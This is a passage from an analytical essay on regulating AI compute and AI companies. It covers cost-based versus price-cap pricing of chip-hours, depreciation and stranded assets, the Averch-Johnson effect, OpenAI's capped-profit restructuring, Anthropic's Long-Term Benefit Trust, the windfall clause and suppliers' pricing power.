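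If construction had cost 10% more, the first-year price would be $4.34. With a price cap starting at $4.00, customers would still pay $4.00 and investors would absorb the difference.

The price also depends on how many hours the owner sells. If use drops to 60%, spreading the same $14 billion over fewer hours raises the price to $5.33 an hour. A strict cost formula would therefore raise prices when customers leave, whereas an ordinary company cuts them.

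Real construction costs are somewhat higher than in the example. According to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in October 2026 that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion. A gigawatt can power about 500,000 accelerators if each needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of networking and cooling. But buildings and power equipment outlast chips. *The AI Bullwhip* (Tunguz, 2026) puts the facility alone at $20 billion per gigawatt. If the regulator wrote off the facility over 20 years and the other $30 billion over five, first-year revenue would again be $14 billion and the price $4.00.

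### Chip life matters more than the allowed return

The cost of capital for AI data centres swung sharply during 2026. In June, a builder raised $1.59 billion at 7% for a data centre serving CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, after paying 10% the previous November, according to Stan's *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months* (2026). CoreWeave's own debt cost more than 10% in July, according to Mint's *The riskiest corner of the AI trade is crashing into higher rates*. By mid-October, some of its bonds yielded 15% to 16%, according to KSL's *Private credit roundup*. Around the start of December, one of its bonds yielded about 16.7%, according to The Business Times' *CoreWeave kicks off sale of US$4.3 billion loan tied to Meta*.

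Applying these rates to the whole $40 billion gives only a rough sense of how much they matter, because owners raise money through both debt and shares, and the yield on a distressed bond includes a large allowance for default.

| Return on capital | Where a similar rate applied in 2026 | First-year price per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | US Treasury bonds | $3.42 |
| 7% | Bonds for a CoreWeave data centre, June | $3.65 |
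| 10% | The example | $4.00 |
| 16.7% | CoreWeave's own bonds, around 1 December | $4.76 |

Going from the cheapest capital in the table to the most expensive adds $1.34. Shortening the depreciation period from five years to three adds $1.52, bringing the first-year price to about $5.52. A hearing on how long a chip lasts would therefore matter more than one on the rate of return, which is the traditional focus of utility hearings.

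### The regulated price against the market price

Several market prices can be compared with the $4.00 figure. One index put the hourly rent of a B300, one of Nvidia's most advanced chips, at $4.55 in late November 2025, $7.72 at the end of October 2026 and $7.19 about a month later, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. SpaceX had been charging smaller customers $15 or more for Blackwell chips, the same generation as the B300, and cut the price to between $10 and $12. Sen, in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, reports that the new prices are closer to what SpaceX's biggest customers already paid.

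Compute is much cheaper on long contracts. In Cape Fear Advisors' comparison of disclosed deals, contracts of three to six months bring in about $40 million per megawatt a year, three-year contracts just over $20 million, and five-year contracts between $9.7 million and $18.7 million. If the example data centre draws a gigawatt, its regulated revenue in the first year is $14 million per megawatt, which is in the middle of the five-year range and about a third of the short-term price.

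A cost-based price would give customers short-term access at roughly the price of a long commitment. If that price were $4.00 per chip-hour and the market price were $7.19, customers could resell their access at a profit of $3.19 an hour, or about $11 billion a year across 3.5 billion chip-hours. Far more customers would apply than the data centre could serve, and someone would have to ration access by quota, queue or another method. A regulator could reduce the problem by reserving the cost-based price for customers who sign for five years and letting the price of any remaining hours float.

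The market price can also fall below cost. In early 2023, on-demand rents for Nvidia's H100 passed $9 an hour, according to Tunguz. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that a one-year H100 contract cost $1.70 an hour by October 2025 and had recovered to $2.35 by March 2026. On-demand and one-year prices are not strictly comparable, but no depreciation schedule would have followed that path. Another fall may have begun in November 2026. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* cites an unnamed executive's claim that multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had dropped 30–40% within weeks.

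A price cap would have the same difficulty unless the regulator guessed X correctly. Suppose the price in the example starts at $4.00 and inflation is 3%. With X at 10%, five years of sales bring in about $60.9 billion, close to the $62 billion that the cost formula allows. With X at 30%, they bring in $41.1 billion, which after $10 billion of operating costs is not enough to return the investors' $40 billion. A regulator could reasonably estimate that new chips improve by 30% a year, but that improvement doesn't reduce the cost of chips already installed.

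A 1978 American law required electric utilities to buy power from independent producers. Regulators based the price in long contracts partly on forecasts of fuel costs. Fuel then became cheaper than forecast, and customers overpaid for years, according to Phenomenal World.

### Who pays for obsolete chips?

An asset is stranded when it can no longer earn back the money its owner invested in it. Suppose better chips arrive after two years and push the market rent of the old ones down to $2.00 an hour. The owner still has $24 billion to recover. At that rent, the chips earn about $5 billion a year after operating costs. Three more years of that income are worth about $12.5 billion at a 10% discount rate, so the other $11.5 billion is stranded.

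The cost formula would still set the price at $3.54 in the third year. If half the customers left for cheaper suppliers, the price for the rest would have to rise to $7.08, and more would leave. A regulator could stop this cycle by forbidding customers to leave, making investors take the loss, or charging taxpayers. When American states opened electricity generation to competition in the 1990s, many let utilities recover the stranded costs of old power stations through a surcharge on customers' bills.

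Basing prices on the average cost of old and new equipment also causes problems. Suppose the body opens a second data centre in the third year, at the same cost but with chips twice as fast. Across both sites, the work one old chip does in an hour would cost about $2.51. A rival with only new chips could charge $2.00 for the same work. Electric utilities now have the reverse problem, because new grid equipment costs more than the old average. American Affairs warns that if new data centres paid the average price, other customers would have to cover part of the cost of serving them.

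Faster depreciation would reduce the risk but raise prices in the early years. A regulator could write off the $40 billion over five years in the proportions 5:4:3:2:1, with a third written off in the first year. The first-year price would then be $5.52, the same as with three-year depreciation, but the fifth-year price would be only $1.41. That path is more plausible for a technology that keeps improving. Regulators have often resisted faster depreciation because customers notice high prices now more than the risk of stranded assets later. Telephone commissions wrote off equipment slowly for decades, and by the 1980s the companies had a large backlog of obsolete equipment that customers had not yet paid for.

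Electric utilities have begun to protect themselves with long contracts. AEP Ohio requires new data centres of 25 megawatts or more to sign for 12 years and pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less. Knowledge Problem's *Paying for Power in the Age of AI* reports that the utility cut its forecast of new demand from about 30 gigawatts to about 13. A compute body could use the same kind of contract with a five-year term, which would be long enough to pay for the chips.

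Chips can also hold their value longer than accountants expect. In autumn 2026 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found that rents were 9% to 143% higher than six-year straight-line depreciation would imply, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Rents had risen that year even for the A100, a chip from 2020. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, and it measured rents near the peak of a shortage, so this is poor evidence that chips last six years in normal times. But it shows that a regulator could set depreciation too fast as well as too slow.

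### The reward for owning too much

Averch and Johnson (1962), in *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint*, showed that rate-of-return regulation can encourage a firm to use more capital than it needs. If investors would accept a return of c and the regulator allows r, the firm's profit beyond what investors require is

(r − c) × B

so the firm gains by increasing B whenever r is higher than c. It passes its operating costs on to customers with no profit at all.

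Suppose the regulator allows the example data centre a 12% return when investors would accept 10%, and customers want 20% more computing. The owner could hire engineers for $500 million a year to make the software more efficient, or buy another 100,000 accelerators for $8 billion. In the first year, the accelerators would cost customers $2.56 billion in depreciation and return, about five times as much as the engineers. But the owner would earn $160 million more than investors require by buying the accelerators, and nothing extra by hiring the engineers.

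The result depends on the allowed return being higher than the cost of capital. Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Averch-Johnson Effect (AJ Effect)* adds that it also rests on assumptions about how both will change. If the allowed return equals the cost of capital, the owner has no reason to prefer chips to engineers. If it is lower, the owner wants to invest as little as possible. The regulator must also be limiting the firm's profits in practice and be willing to add the new equipment to the rate base. In Averch and Johnson's model, the waste grows as the allowed return falls towards the cost of capital, because the firm needs more capital to justify each dollar of profit, and disappears only when the two are equal.

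They applied the model to telephones and telegraphs, and found that a firm may enter another regulated market even if it loses money there. The equipment it uses in the second market increases its total rate base, so it can earn more in the first. The firm might also drive out lower-cost rivals. A chartered compute body could do the same by starting to run models for hospitals, for example, unless its charter prohibited it.

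Economists still disagree about how large the effect is in practice. The average price that investor-owned electric utilities charged households rose 93% between 2000 and 2024, and publicly owned utilities charged less every year in that period. Phenomenal World, which reports these figures and favours public ownership, acknowledges the dispute over whether overinvestment explains the gap. Public utilities have no shareholders to pay, which could account for some of the gap. American Affairs offers more direct evidence, saying that many utilities vigorously oppose large customers who offer to pay for their own grid connections. This opposition makes much more sense if utilities profit from owning the equipment than if they only want to keep their costs down.

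A fixed allowed return on compute could reward overbuilding in one season and stop all building in the next. If the allowed return were 10%, a company that could raise money at 7% in June would want as many chips as possible, while one that had to pay 16% in October would want none. Utility commissions often take most of a year to revise an allowed return, so they might not keep up with such changes in financing costs.

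### Is extra compute a fault?

A government that wants more domestic computing power might welcome the Averch–Johnson effect. In the 1950s and 1960s, guaranteed profits gave electric utilities the confidence to build power stations ahead of demand, and prices fell, according to Phenomenal World. An allowed return slightly above the cost of capital would work as an off-budget subsidy for building data centres, paid by customers.

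A rate-of-return limit would let the owner earn more with every chip it added, which is dangerous if the charter exists to make AI development more careful. The owner would have both the money and the motive to lobby for larger clusters. Spare chips also make it easier to start a very large training run at short notice.

Yet rate-of-return regulation would make a pause cheaper for the owner. Suppose the regulator shuts the example data centre for a month after a dangerous test result. Under a price cap of $4.00 per chip-hour, the owner loses almost $1.2 billion in revenue and still has to pay most of its costs. Under rate-of-return regulation, the regulator could let the owner recover that money by adding about 33 cents to the price of each chip-hour over the following year. The owner would have much less reason to fight the order, but its customers would have more because they would cover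 the loss.

A charter regulator could keep this advantage and limit the overbuilding by deciding what enters the rate base. Many American utilities must obtain a certificate of public need before they build a large power station, and commissions can refuse a return on equipment that isn't "used and useful". With similar powers over compute, the regulator would control how much capacity the chartered body could profitably own. Some states also let utilities earn a return on energy-efficiency programmes, which would otherwise bring them no profit. A charter could treat physical security and safety testing the same way. Companies would then have an incentive to describe ordinary engineering as safety work and to choose expensive tests over good ones, so somebody would still need to judge the work itself.

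Price caps create a safety problem because the firm keeps every dollar it saves, whether by improving the cooling system or by hiring fewer security guards. Telephone regulators could detect worsening service by counting faults and timing repairs, but poor security may go unnoticed until someone steals a model. I would therefore not trust a price cap for a frontier developer without separate, enforceable spending or performance standards for safety.

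### Chip-hours, tokens or access?

A regulator also has to choose the unit whose price it controls. A chip-hour is the easiest to check, because data centres already record it for billing. But an hour on a B300 provides much more computing than an hour on an H100, so each type of chip needs its own price. S&P Global Energy, which publishes reference prices for oil and gas, began assessing compute prices in late 2026. Its assessments cover four Nvidia chips, with separate prices for on-demand rental and for cheaper rental that the provider can interrupt. A company under a cap could still raise charges for storage and networking, or retire a capped chip early and introduce an uncapped one.

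A cap on token prices would be closer to what most users buy. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* already combines the prices of many models into one average rate per million tokens. However, the supplier has much control over how many tokens a job takes. Suppose a model answers a question with 20,000 tokens at $1 per million, which costs 2 cents. If its successor costs half as much per token but uses 200,000 tokens to reason through the question, the customer pays 10 cents, five times as much, even though the supplier has complied with the cap.

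Without a price cap, American companies paid 41% less per token in September 2026 than in March, according to Világgazdaság's *Fekete október* (2026). But their spending on tokens had grown thirteenfold between January 2025 and early 2026, and the research firm Gartner estimates that an agent can use 5 to 30 times as many tokens on a task as a simple chatbot. Much of the extra spending paid for more work, so it doesn't prove that suppliers padded their answers.

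*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that token prices fell during the year while chip rents rose. A cap on tokens set at the previous year's price would probably have had no effect, while a cap on chip-hours would have caused a shortage. A regulator that controlled only token prices could also leave developers with rising rents and a fixed selling price.

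The third option is to cap the price of access to a model, such as a monthly subscription. A supplier could then keep the price at $20 but lower the quality, by quietly replacing the model with a smaller one or giving it less time to reason. Statisticians adjust computer prices for improvements in speed and memory, and a regulator could try something similar by dividing the price of access by a measure of the model's quality. If the price rises 20% and quality rises 50%, the adjusted price falls by 20%. But no single number captures how useful a model is to both a programmer and a doctor, and developers would train their models to do well on whatever test the regulator used.

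Chip-hours look like the best of the three for a body that owns data centres. For models, a regulator could require developers to publish their prices and treat similar customers equally, without controlling price levels, as long as customers can choose among several developers. A single authorised project would be harder to regulate because it would have no rivals.

### Cheap capital and slow decisions

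The best argument for cost-of-service regulation is that investors accept lower returns when they expect to get their money back. CoreWeave's finances show how large the difference can be. Its own bonds yielded 16.7% while banks were selling a $4.3 billion loan, secured on its chips and a contract with Meta, at 3.25 percentage points above a benchmark rate, according to The Business Times. If the benchmark was between 4% and 5%, the loan cost about 8%. On $40 billion of capital, the gap between 8% and 16.7% comes to about $1 per chip-hour in the first year.

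A charter that guaranteed revenue might attract capital on similar terms, but the Meta loan was cheap because a rich customer had promised to pay. A regulator's promise depends on customers who may leave or go bankrupt. NOWnews reports that SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic and Google let the customer cancel with 90 days' notice after an initial period. Anthropic also reportedly decided not to renew a lease on about 50,000 H200 chips. A chartered body would need firmer contracts, or a legal monopoly that left customers with no other supplier.

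Private companies can get much of the benefit without a charter. The five-year contracts that Cape Fear Advisors lists already offer a low price in return for a long commitment. The largest owners of compute gain even less from a guarantee. Mint reports that companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet have had little trouble with rising interest rates so far. Cheap capital is therefore a better reason to charter a new public-interest builder than to put Google's data centres under rate-of-return regulation.

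These savings come with a risk of slower innovation. A firm that recovers its costs regardless has little to gain from a cheaper cooling system or a better chip, since customers receive the savings at the next review. It may also delay replacing old chips until it has written them off. Knowledge Problem describes how utilities neglect digital technology that gets more out of existing wires, because building more wires increases their rate base. The equivalent for AI would be neglecting software improvements, which have produced much of the fall in the cost of a given capability.

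The Bell System complicates this argument. AT&T and its local companies were regulated monopolies when Bell Labs, which they funded, invented the transistor in 1947. Steady revenue can pay for research that no competitive firm would risk. But AT&T was slow to let customers connect equipment made by other companies, and answering machines and modems spread faster once regulators forced it to allow them. A chartered AI body might likewise do excellent basic research but be slow to let others build on it.

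Cost-based prices make the most sense for the parts of a data centre that change slowly. Buildings, cooling and grid connections last for decades, so cheap capital saves a lot, and a year's delay in setting a price does little harm. Five-year contracts would suit chips better, with fast depreciation and perhaps a profit-sharing rule like the FCC's. Models change too quickly for either formula, because a developer would probably replace a model before a commission could finish a hearing on its price.

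## Can an AI company's own charter cap returns and bind it to a public purpose?

Two leading AI developers wrote public-interest terms into their founding documents, although no law required it. OpenAI put a nonprofit in charge of the company and, until October 2025, limited what its investors could receive. Anthropic never limited returns, but it gave people with no financial stake in the company the right to elect most of its board.

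### A hundred times the investment

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and raised $130.5 million in donations. By 2019 its leaders had decided they needed billions of dollars for compute and staff, so they created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from legal scholars, AI researchers and former OpenAI employees, sets out the terms. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and investors and employees signed agreements that OpenAI's mission came before their returns. Only a minority of directors could have a financial stake, and those who did couldn't vote on payouts. The nonprofit would also govern any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that OpenAI built.

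OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in and expected to set lower caps for later investors. Any returns above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an investor paid $10 million for 1% of everything OpenAI would ever pay out.

| Total payout | 1% share | Investor keeps | Nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million | $0 |
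| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | $0 |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion |
| $5 trillion | $50 billion | $1 billion | $49 billion |

The cap makes no difference until OpenAI has paid out $100 billion. By comparison, a utility investor who earned 9.7% a year and reinvested it all would need about fifty years to multiply the original stake by 100.

Even so, the cap could be expensive for someone who believed in extreme outcomes. Take an investor who gives OpenAI a 70% chance of returning nothing, a 25% chance of returning 5 times the investment, a 4% chance of 50 times and a 1% chance of 1,000 times. Without a cap, the expected return is

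0.25 × 5 + 0.04 × 50 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 13.25 times the investment

With the cap, the last term falls from 10 to 1 and the total falls to 4.25. The cap applies in only one case out of a hundred, but it removes two-thirds of the expected return. If the investor thought the extreme outcome had only one chance in ten thousand, the cap would cost less than 3% of the expected return. OpenAI told investors in 2019 that success would probably create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe them, so the cap reduced expected returns most for investors who believed this claim.

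Later caps were much lower. Press reports in 2023 said that Microsoft could receive $92 billion in profit on top of the $13 billion it had invested, for a total of about eight times its investment. But OpenAI reportedly changed its terms that year so that the caps would rise by 20% annually from 2025. At that rate, a 100-fold cap would exceed 600-fold after ten years.

### Would capped investors behave differently?

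In the 2026 law-review article *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, Weiss doubts that profit caps do much to change investors' behaviour. Many of the biggest investors in AI are technology companies that want early access to models or customers for their own products. They can also profit from other contracts with the AI company. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. If Microsoft made a 20% margin on those sales, it would earn $50 billion that a cap on returns from its OpenAI shares would not limit. A regulator that wanted an effective cap would have to examine an investor's sales to the company as well as its dividends.

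Weiss also argues that a cap could make investors less willing to give up money today for a larger gain later, which stricter safety work often requires. But investors who gain nothing from an extreme success have less reason to push a company to race for one. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how close the company is to its cap.

### How the cap came off

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors who could ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years. A $40 billion investment led by SoftBank in 2025 could have shrunk to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year. OpenAI said in December 2024 that investors putting in such large sums wanted conventional shares and a less unusual structure. Its first restructuring plan would also have ended the nonprofit's control.

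In May 2025, Sam Altman gave another reason for removing the caps. He said the capped structure had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong developers. Competition could keep profits below a 100-fold cap, but then the highest caps would cost investors almost nothing, and removing them would do little to attract capital. His argument is a better reason to drop the lower caps or to get rid of a complicated set of claims.

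*Not for Private Gain* asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee OpenAI's charitable assets, to stop the plan. It argued mainly that no amount of money could advance the nonprofit's purpose as much as control of a leading AI company. It also warned that the plan would replace directors' duty to the public, which the attorneys general could enforce, with duties that only shareholders could enforce. Removing the cap might transfer enormous wealth from the public to investors.

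OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The two attorneys general let a revised plan go ahead in October, on several conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, had to keep the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's safety committee can stop a model's release, and its chair may not sit on the company's board. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before making major changes to its governance.

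| | From 2019 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The nonprofit's board | The Foundation, which appoints all directors and can remove them |
| Purpose and profit | Purpose comes first | Purpose comes first on safety and security; directors balance the two elsewhere |
| Investors' returns | Capped, with the excess going to the nonprofit | Uncapped |
| Ownership of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | The company, with Microsoft able to use its models until 2032 |

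The Foundation is not fully independent of the company it controls, because their boards overlap. At first, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board, so to replace that board they would have had to remove themselves or one another. Delaware required the Foundation to have at least two directors who were not on the company's board within a year.

### What the Foundation got instead

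The Foundation received about 26% of the new company, worth roughly $130 billion at the time. Microsoft received about 27%, worth about $135 billion, and employees and other investors got the rest. If the press reports about Microsoft's old cap were right, its remaining payouts could not have exceeded $105 billion, so the cap already limited what its investment was worth.

Whether the Foundation gained from the new terms depends on how much OpenAI eventually pays out. Suppose the old terms capped investors' and employees' claims at a total of $500 billion, an invented figure. If OpenAI paid out $500 billion, the Foundation would have received nothing under the old terms, but its 26% share would now bring it $130 billion. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the Foundation would have received $4.5 trillion under the old terms and would now get $1.3 trillion. In this example, the new terms are better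 for the Foundation if the total payout is below about $676 billion, and worse if it is above that. The Foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would recover some of the difference if OpenAI were extremely successful.

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued to undo the conversion. A judge dismissed the case in May 2026 after a jury found that he had sued too late, according to WPXI's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*. The verdict therefore did not decide whether the conversion broke any promise to OpenAI's donors.

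OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026. In September, Altman ruled out listing that year because he wanted to put safety first, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (Revell, 2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in November that he expected the company to be ready in 2027, according to *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026). By the start of December, the target was the first half of 2027, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026).

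### What a public benefit corporation owes the public

OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in the company's certificate of incorporation. The law doesn't specify how much weight to give each. Directors normally meet this duty if they are well informed, have no conflict of interest, and don't make a decision that no sensible person would approve.

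Only shareholders, not members of the public, can sue directors for striking the wrong balance. They need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, 2% of OpenAI is worth $25 billion. A listing would let far more shareholders sue, but most of them would have bought their shares to make money.

Weiss thinks the public-benefit form adds little. Directors of ordinary Delaware companies can already spend money on safety if they can plausibly argue that it helps shareholders in the long run, and courts rarely second-guess them. The public-benefit form does give directors a clearer defence when a safety decision will never pay for itself. But it sets no ceiling on profits, dividends or share prices, so a public benefit corporation could return 1,000 times its investors' money without owing any of it to anyone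 else.

A company can also give up public benefit status fairly easily. Since 2020, Delaware has let a public benefit corporation become an ordinary one if holders of a simple majority of the voting shares approve, unless its certificate of incorporation requires more. Musk's xAI began as a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023 and had dropped that status by May 2024.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic wanted stronger protection than the public-benefit form provides, so in 2023 it created a special class of shares for its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that these shares let the trustees elect a gradually increasing number of directors. By the time Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, the Trust could elect four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50,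 breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a design with five trustees who have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and trustees elect their successors. Anthropic (2026) reported in January that the Trust had appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court.

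The Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes. But a majority of the board can, and the Trust can elect and remove the directors who form that majority. This gives the trustees real legal power, provided they are willing to use it and nobody can take it away.

Critics have questioned the second condition for years. Before the listing, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. Anthropic's 2023 terms did let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Companies often include such a provision in case an experiment goes badly, but it also lets investors remove the Trust that is supposed to restrain them.

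Enforcement raises a similar problem. According to the post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the company and certain long-standing shareholders may enforce the Trust's founding agreement. The post first describes this as a possible loophole. It then adds an unverified explanation that the arrangement is normal in Delaware and matters only if the Trust breaks its own rules, but still expresses some suspicion. Even if that explanation is correct, the public has no right to enforce the agreement.

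Anthropic changed its charter again as it prepared to go public. It asked shareholders to approve a special share class for its seven founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Under the terms described in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' single share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

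This arrangement protects Anthropic from outside investors better than the Trust alone did. Its weakness is that the founders also own shares, so they grow richer as the company does. The filing warns that the public purpose may lead Anthropic to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. But Mowshowitz notes that, apart from admitting outside evaluators, Anthropic doesn't plan to slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

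Once most of the company's founders have left and their special share is gone, its board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). This would slow a hostile takeover, but it would also make directors harder to replace through ordinary elections.

None of this limits what shareholders can earn. The Kenyan news site Kahawatungu reports in *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) that 5% of Anthropic's shares will go to a public benefit fund, which would be worth about $55 billion at the offering's valuation of $1.1 trillion. Other shareholders would keep 95% of the gains, however large they became.

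### The windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020) proposes a different private promise, in which an AI company signs a binding agreement to give away part of its profits if they ever exceed a set share of the world's economic output. Because this threshold grows with the world economy, it would not become outdated as a fixed dollar limit would.

In one illustrative schedule, a company gives nothing on yearly profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% between 1% and 10%, and 50% above that. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so the first two thresholds are $120 billion and $1.2 trillion. A company that earned $150 billion would owe

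1% × ($150 billion − $120 billion) = $300 million

A company that earned $2 trillion would owe $10.8 billion in the second band and $160 billion in the third, or about 8.5% of its profits. Investors would keep most of the money even at that scale, so the clause is much milder than OpenAI's original cap.

The clause costs a company almost nothing when it signs, because nobody expects to owe money soon. Signing early matters because a company close to the threshold would have much more to lose. No leading developer is publicly known to have adopted such a clause.

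### Who can change the terms?

A company can amend its charter if its board and enough shareholders agree, and the investors it needs can demand an amendment before they pay. OpenAI's investors did so when its spending was growing fastest. A promise to outsiders is harder to cancel. For example, a windfall clause could give a charity or government the right to sue, so that the company could not cancel the promise on its own. OpenAI's 2025 conditions have survived partly because the attorneys general can enforce them.

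A statutory cap goes further, since shareholders can't vote to remove it. Britain's community interest companies, which are businesses with a social purpose, are a small-scale example. Those with shareholders may generally pay out no more than 35% of distributable profits as dividends. All of these companies must also keep their assets for the community, and they can't become ordinary companies. Britain has loosened the limits over the years, and in 2014 it abolished a separate cap on dividends per share because the cap discouraged investors. A legislature can therefore yield to the same pressure for capital as a board, but it must do so publicly and for every company at once.

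Even good legal terms may not restrain people who control what the company needs. Weiss points out that outside directors may give in to investors, cloud suppliers or founders if the company would otherwise fail. OpenAI's nonprofit board had a clear legal right to dismiss Altman, and did so in November 2023, but it took him back within five days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave.

### Did OpenAI need uncapped capital?

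OpenAI's best argument for removing the cap is how much money frontier AI now requires. It had raised more than $185 billion by June 2026 and was not close to making a profit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI's IPO plans mean for the future* (2026). That is over 1,400 times what it raised in donations. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told the Associated Press that public markets are much bigger than private ones, which matters "if you believe compute is a competitive advantage". Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That would cover only about 9% of the $895.4 billion it has committed to purchases and leases, mostly for compute.

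The companies need outside investors to raise these sums, but those investors don't necessarily need unlimited returns. Someone who bought OpenAI shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion would reach a 100-fold cap only if the company became worth $125 trillion, about a year of the world's economic output, so a cap that high would cost new investors almost nothing. Even a tenfold cap would not limit their returns until OpenAI was worth $12.5 trillion. It would probably deter some investors, though, and shares with different caps would be awkward to trade on a stock exchange. Most of the direct gain from removing the caps went to people who had invested earlier, at much lower valuations.

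A company that chooses to cap its investors' returns also has to compete for money with rivals that don't. Weiss thinks only a few elite start-ups have enough bargaining power to raise money on such unusual terms. A law that applied the same cap to every American developer would put them on equal terms on this point, but investors could still move their money to chipmakers, cloud companies or foreign laboratories that the law did not cover.

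## What happens if suppliers refuse to deal?

A law that capped AI developers' returns would leave their suppliers free to charge whatever they could get. A chartered corporation would face the same problem, because a charter binds only the corporation that holds it. It would still depend on a few chip designers, fabricators and makers of chipmaking machines, on power companies, and on a small pool of skilled staff.

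### Refusing, delaying and overcharging

A supplier might refuse to sell to a public corporation, but whether it could afford to would depend on the corporation's size. Hyperscalers accounted for 56% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2026, so Nvidia could hardly turn away a corporation that had taken over their clusters. It could much more easily refuse one with 1% of the world's AI compute, because other buyers would readily take the chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's data-centre sales to smaller clouds, industrial firms and other businesses almost tripled in a year, to $47.5 billion. Researchers and engineers could also refuse to work for the corporation, and no law short of a military draft could compel them.

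A supplier could also accept the body's order and fill it late. If the world's AI compute doubles every seven months, a cluster that would have been 4% of the total will be 2% when it arrives seven months late. Deliberate delay is hard to prove because the supplier can usually point to a real shortage. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mainly because of multiyear deals for memory. A body that designed its own chips would have to compete with Nvidia for the same memory. Electric utilities generally have a duty to serve, but they can still make a large customer wait years for a connection.

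A supplier could also offer prompt delivery at a price that would use up the body's budget. This would not look like a refusal, and a cost-based cap on the prices the body charges would not prevent it.

### A cap on the body, a profit for the chip maker

Suppose the body may charge its customers cost plus 10%, and chips make up half its cost. The table tracks a unit of service that costs $100 to provide, and assumes the chip maker starts with the 74.8% gross margin that Nvidia reported for the quarter.

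| | Before | After chip prices rise 40% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | $50 | $70 | +$20 |
| Buildings, power and staff | $50 | $50 | $0 |
| Body's 10% margin | $10 | $12 | +$2 |
| Price to customers | $110 | $132 | +$22 |
| Chip maker's gross profit | $37.40 | $57.40 | +$20 |

The body's price rises 20%. The chip maker keeps $20 of the extra $22 and the body keeps $2, even though the body has obeyed its cap. Because the body earns more than before, it has little reason to bargain hard. Replacing the 10% margin with a fixed fee of $10 would remove that incentive, but customers would still pay the chip maker's extra $20. If the body had a fixed budget and couldn't raise its prices, it would have to run about 17% fewer chips.

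The chip maker could go further if compute were scarce. Suppose customers would pay $154 for the same service elsewhere. The chip maker could raise its chip price to $90 before the body's price reached $154. It would then get $40 of the $44 that the cap was meant to save customers, and the body would get the other $4. Competition from Google's and Amazon's chips would limit the increase, as would the risk that the body would buy through a middleman.

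Extending the cap to chips would save customers much more than cutting the body's own margin. Nvidia's operating income was about 67% of its revenue, so chips that sell for $50 cost it roughly $16.50, including research and other overheads. At cost plus 10%, they would sell for about $18, and the body's price would fall from $110 to about $75. Abolishing the body's margin would save customers only $10. But Nvidia might then spend less on research if its chip prices were capped, and its suppliers could raise their prices.

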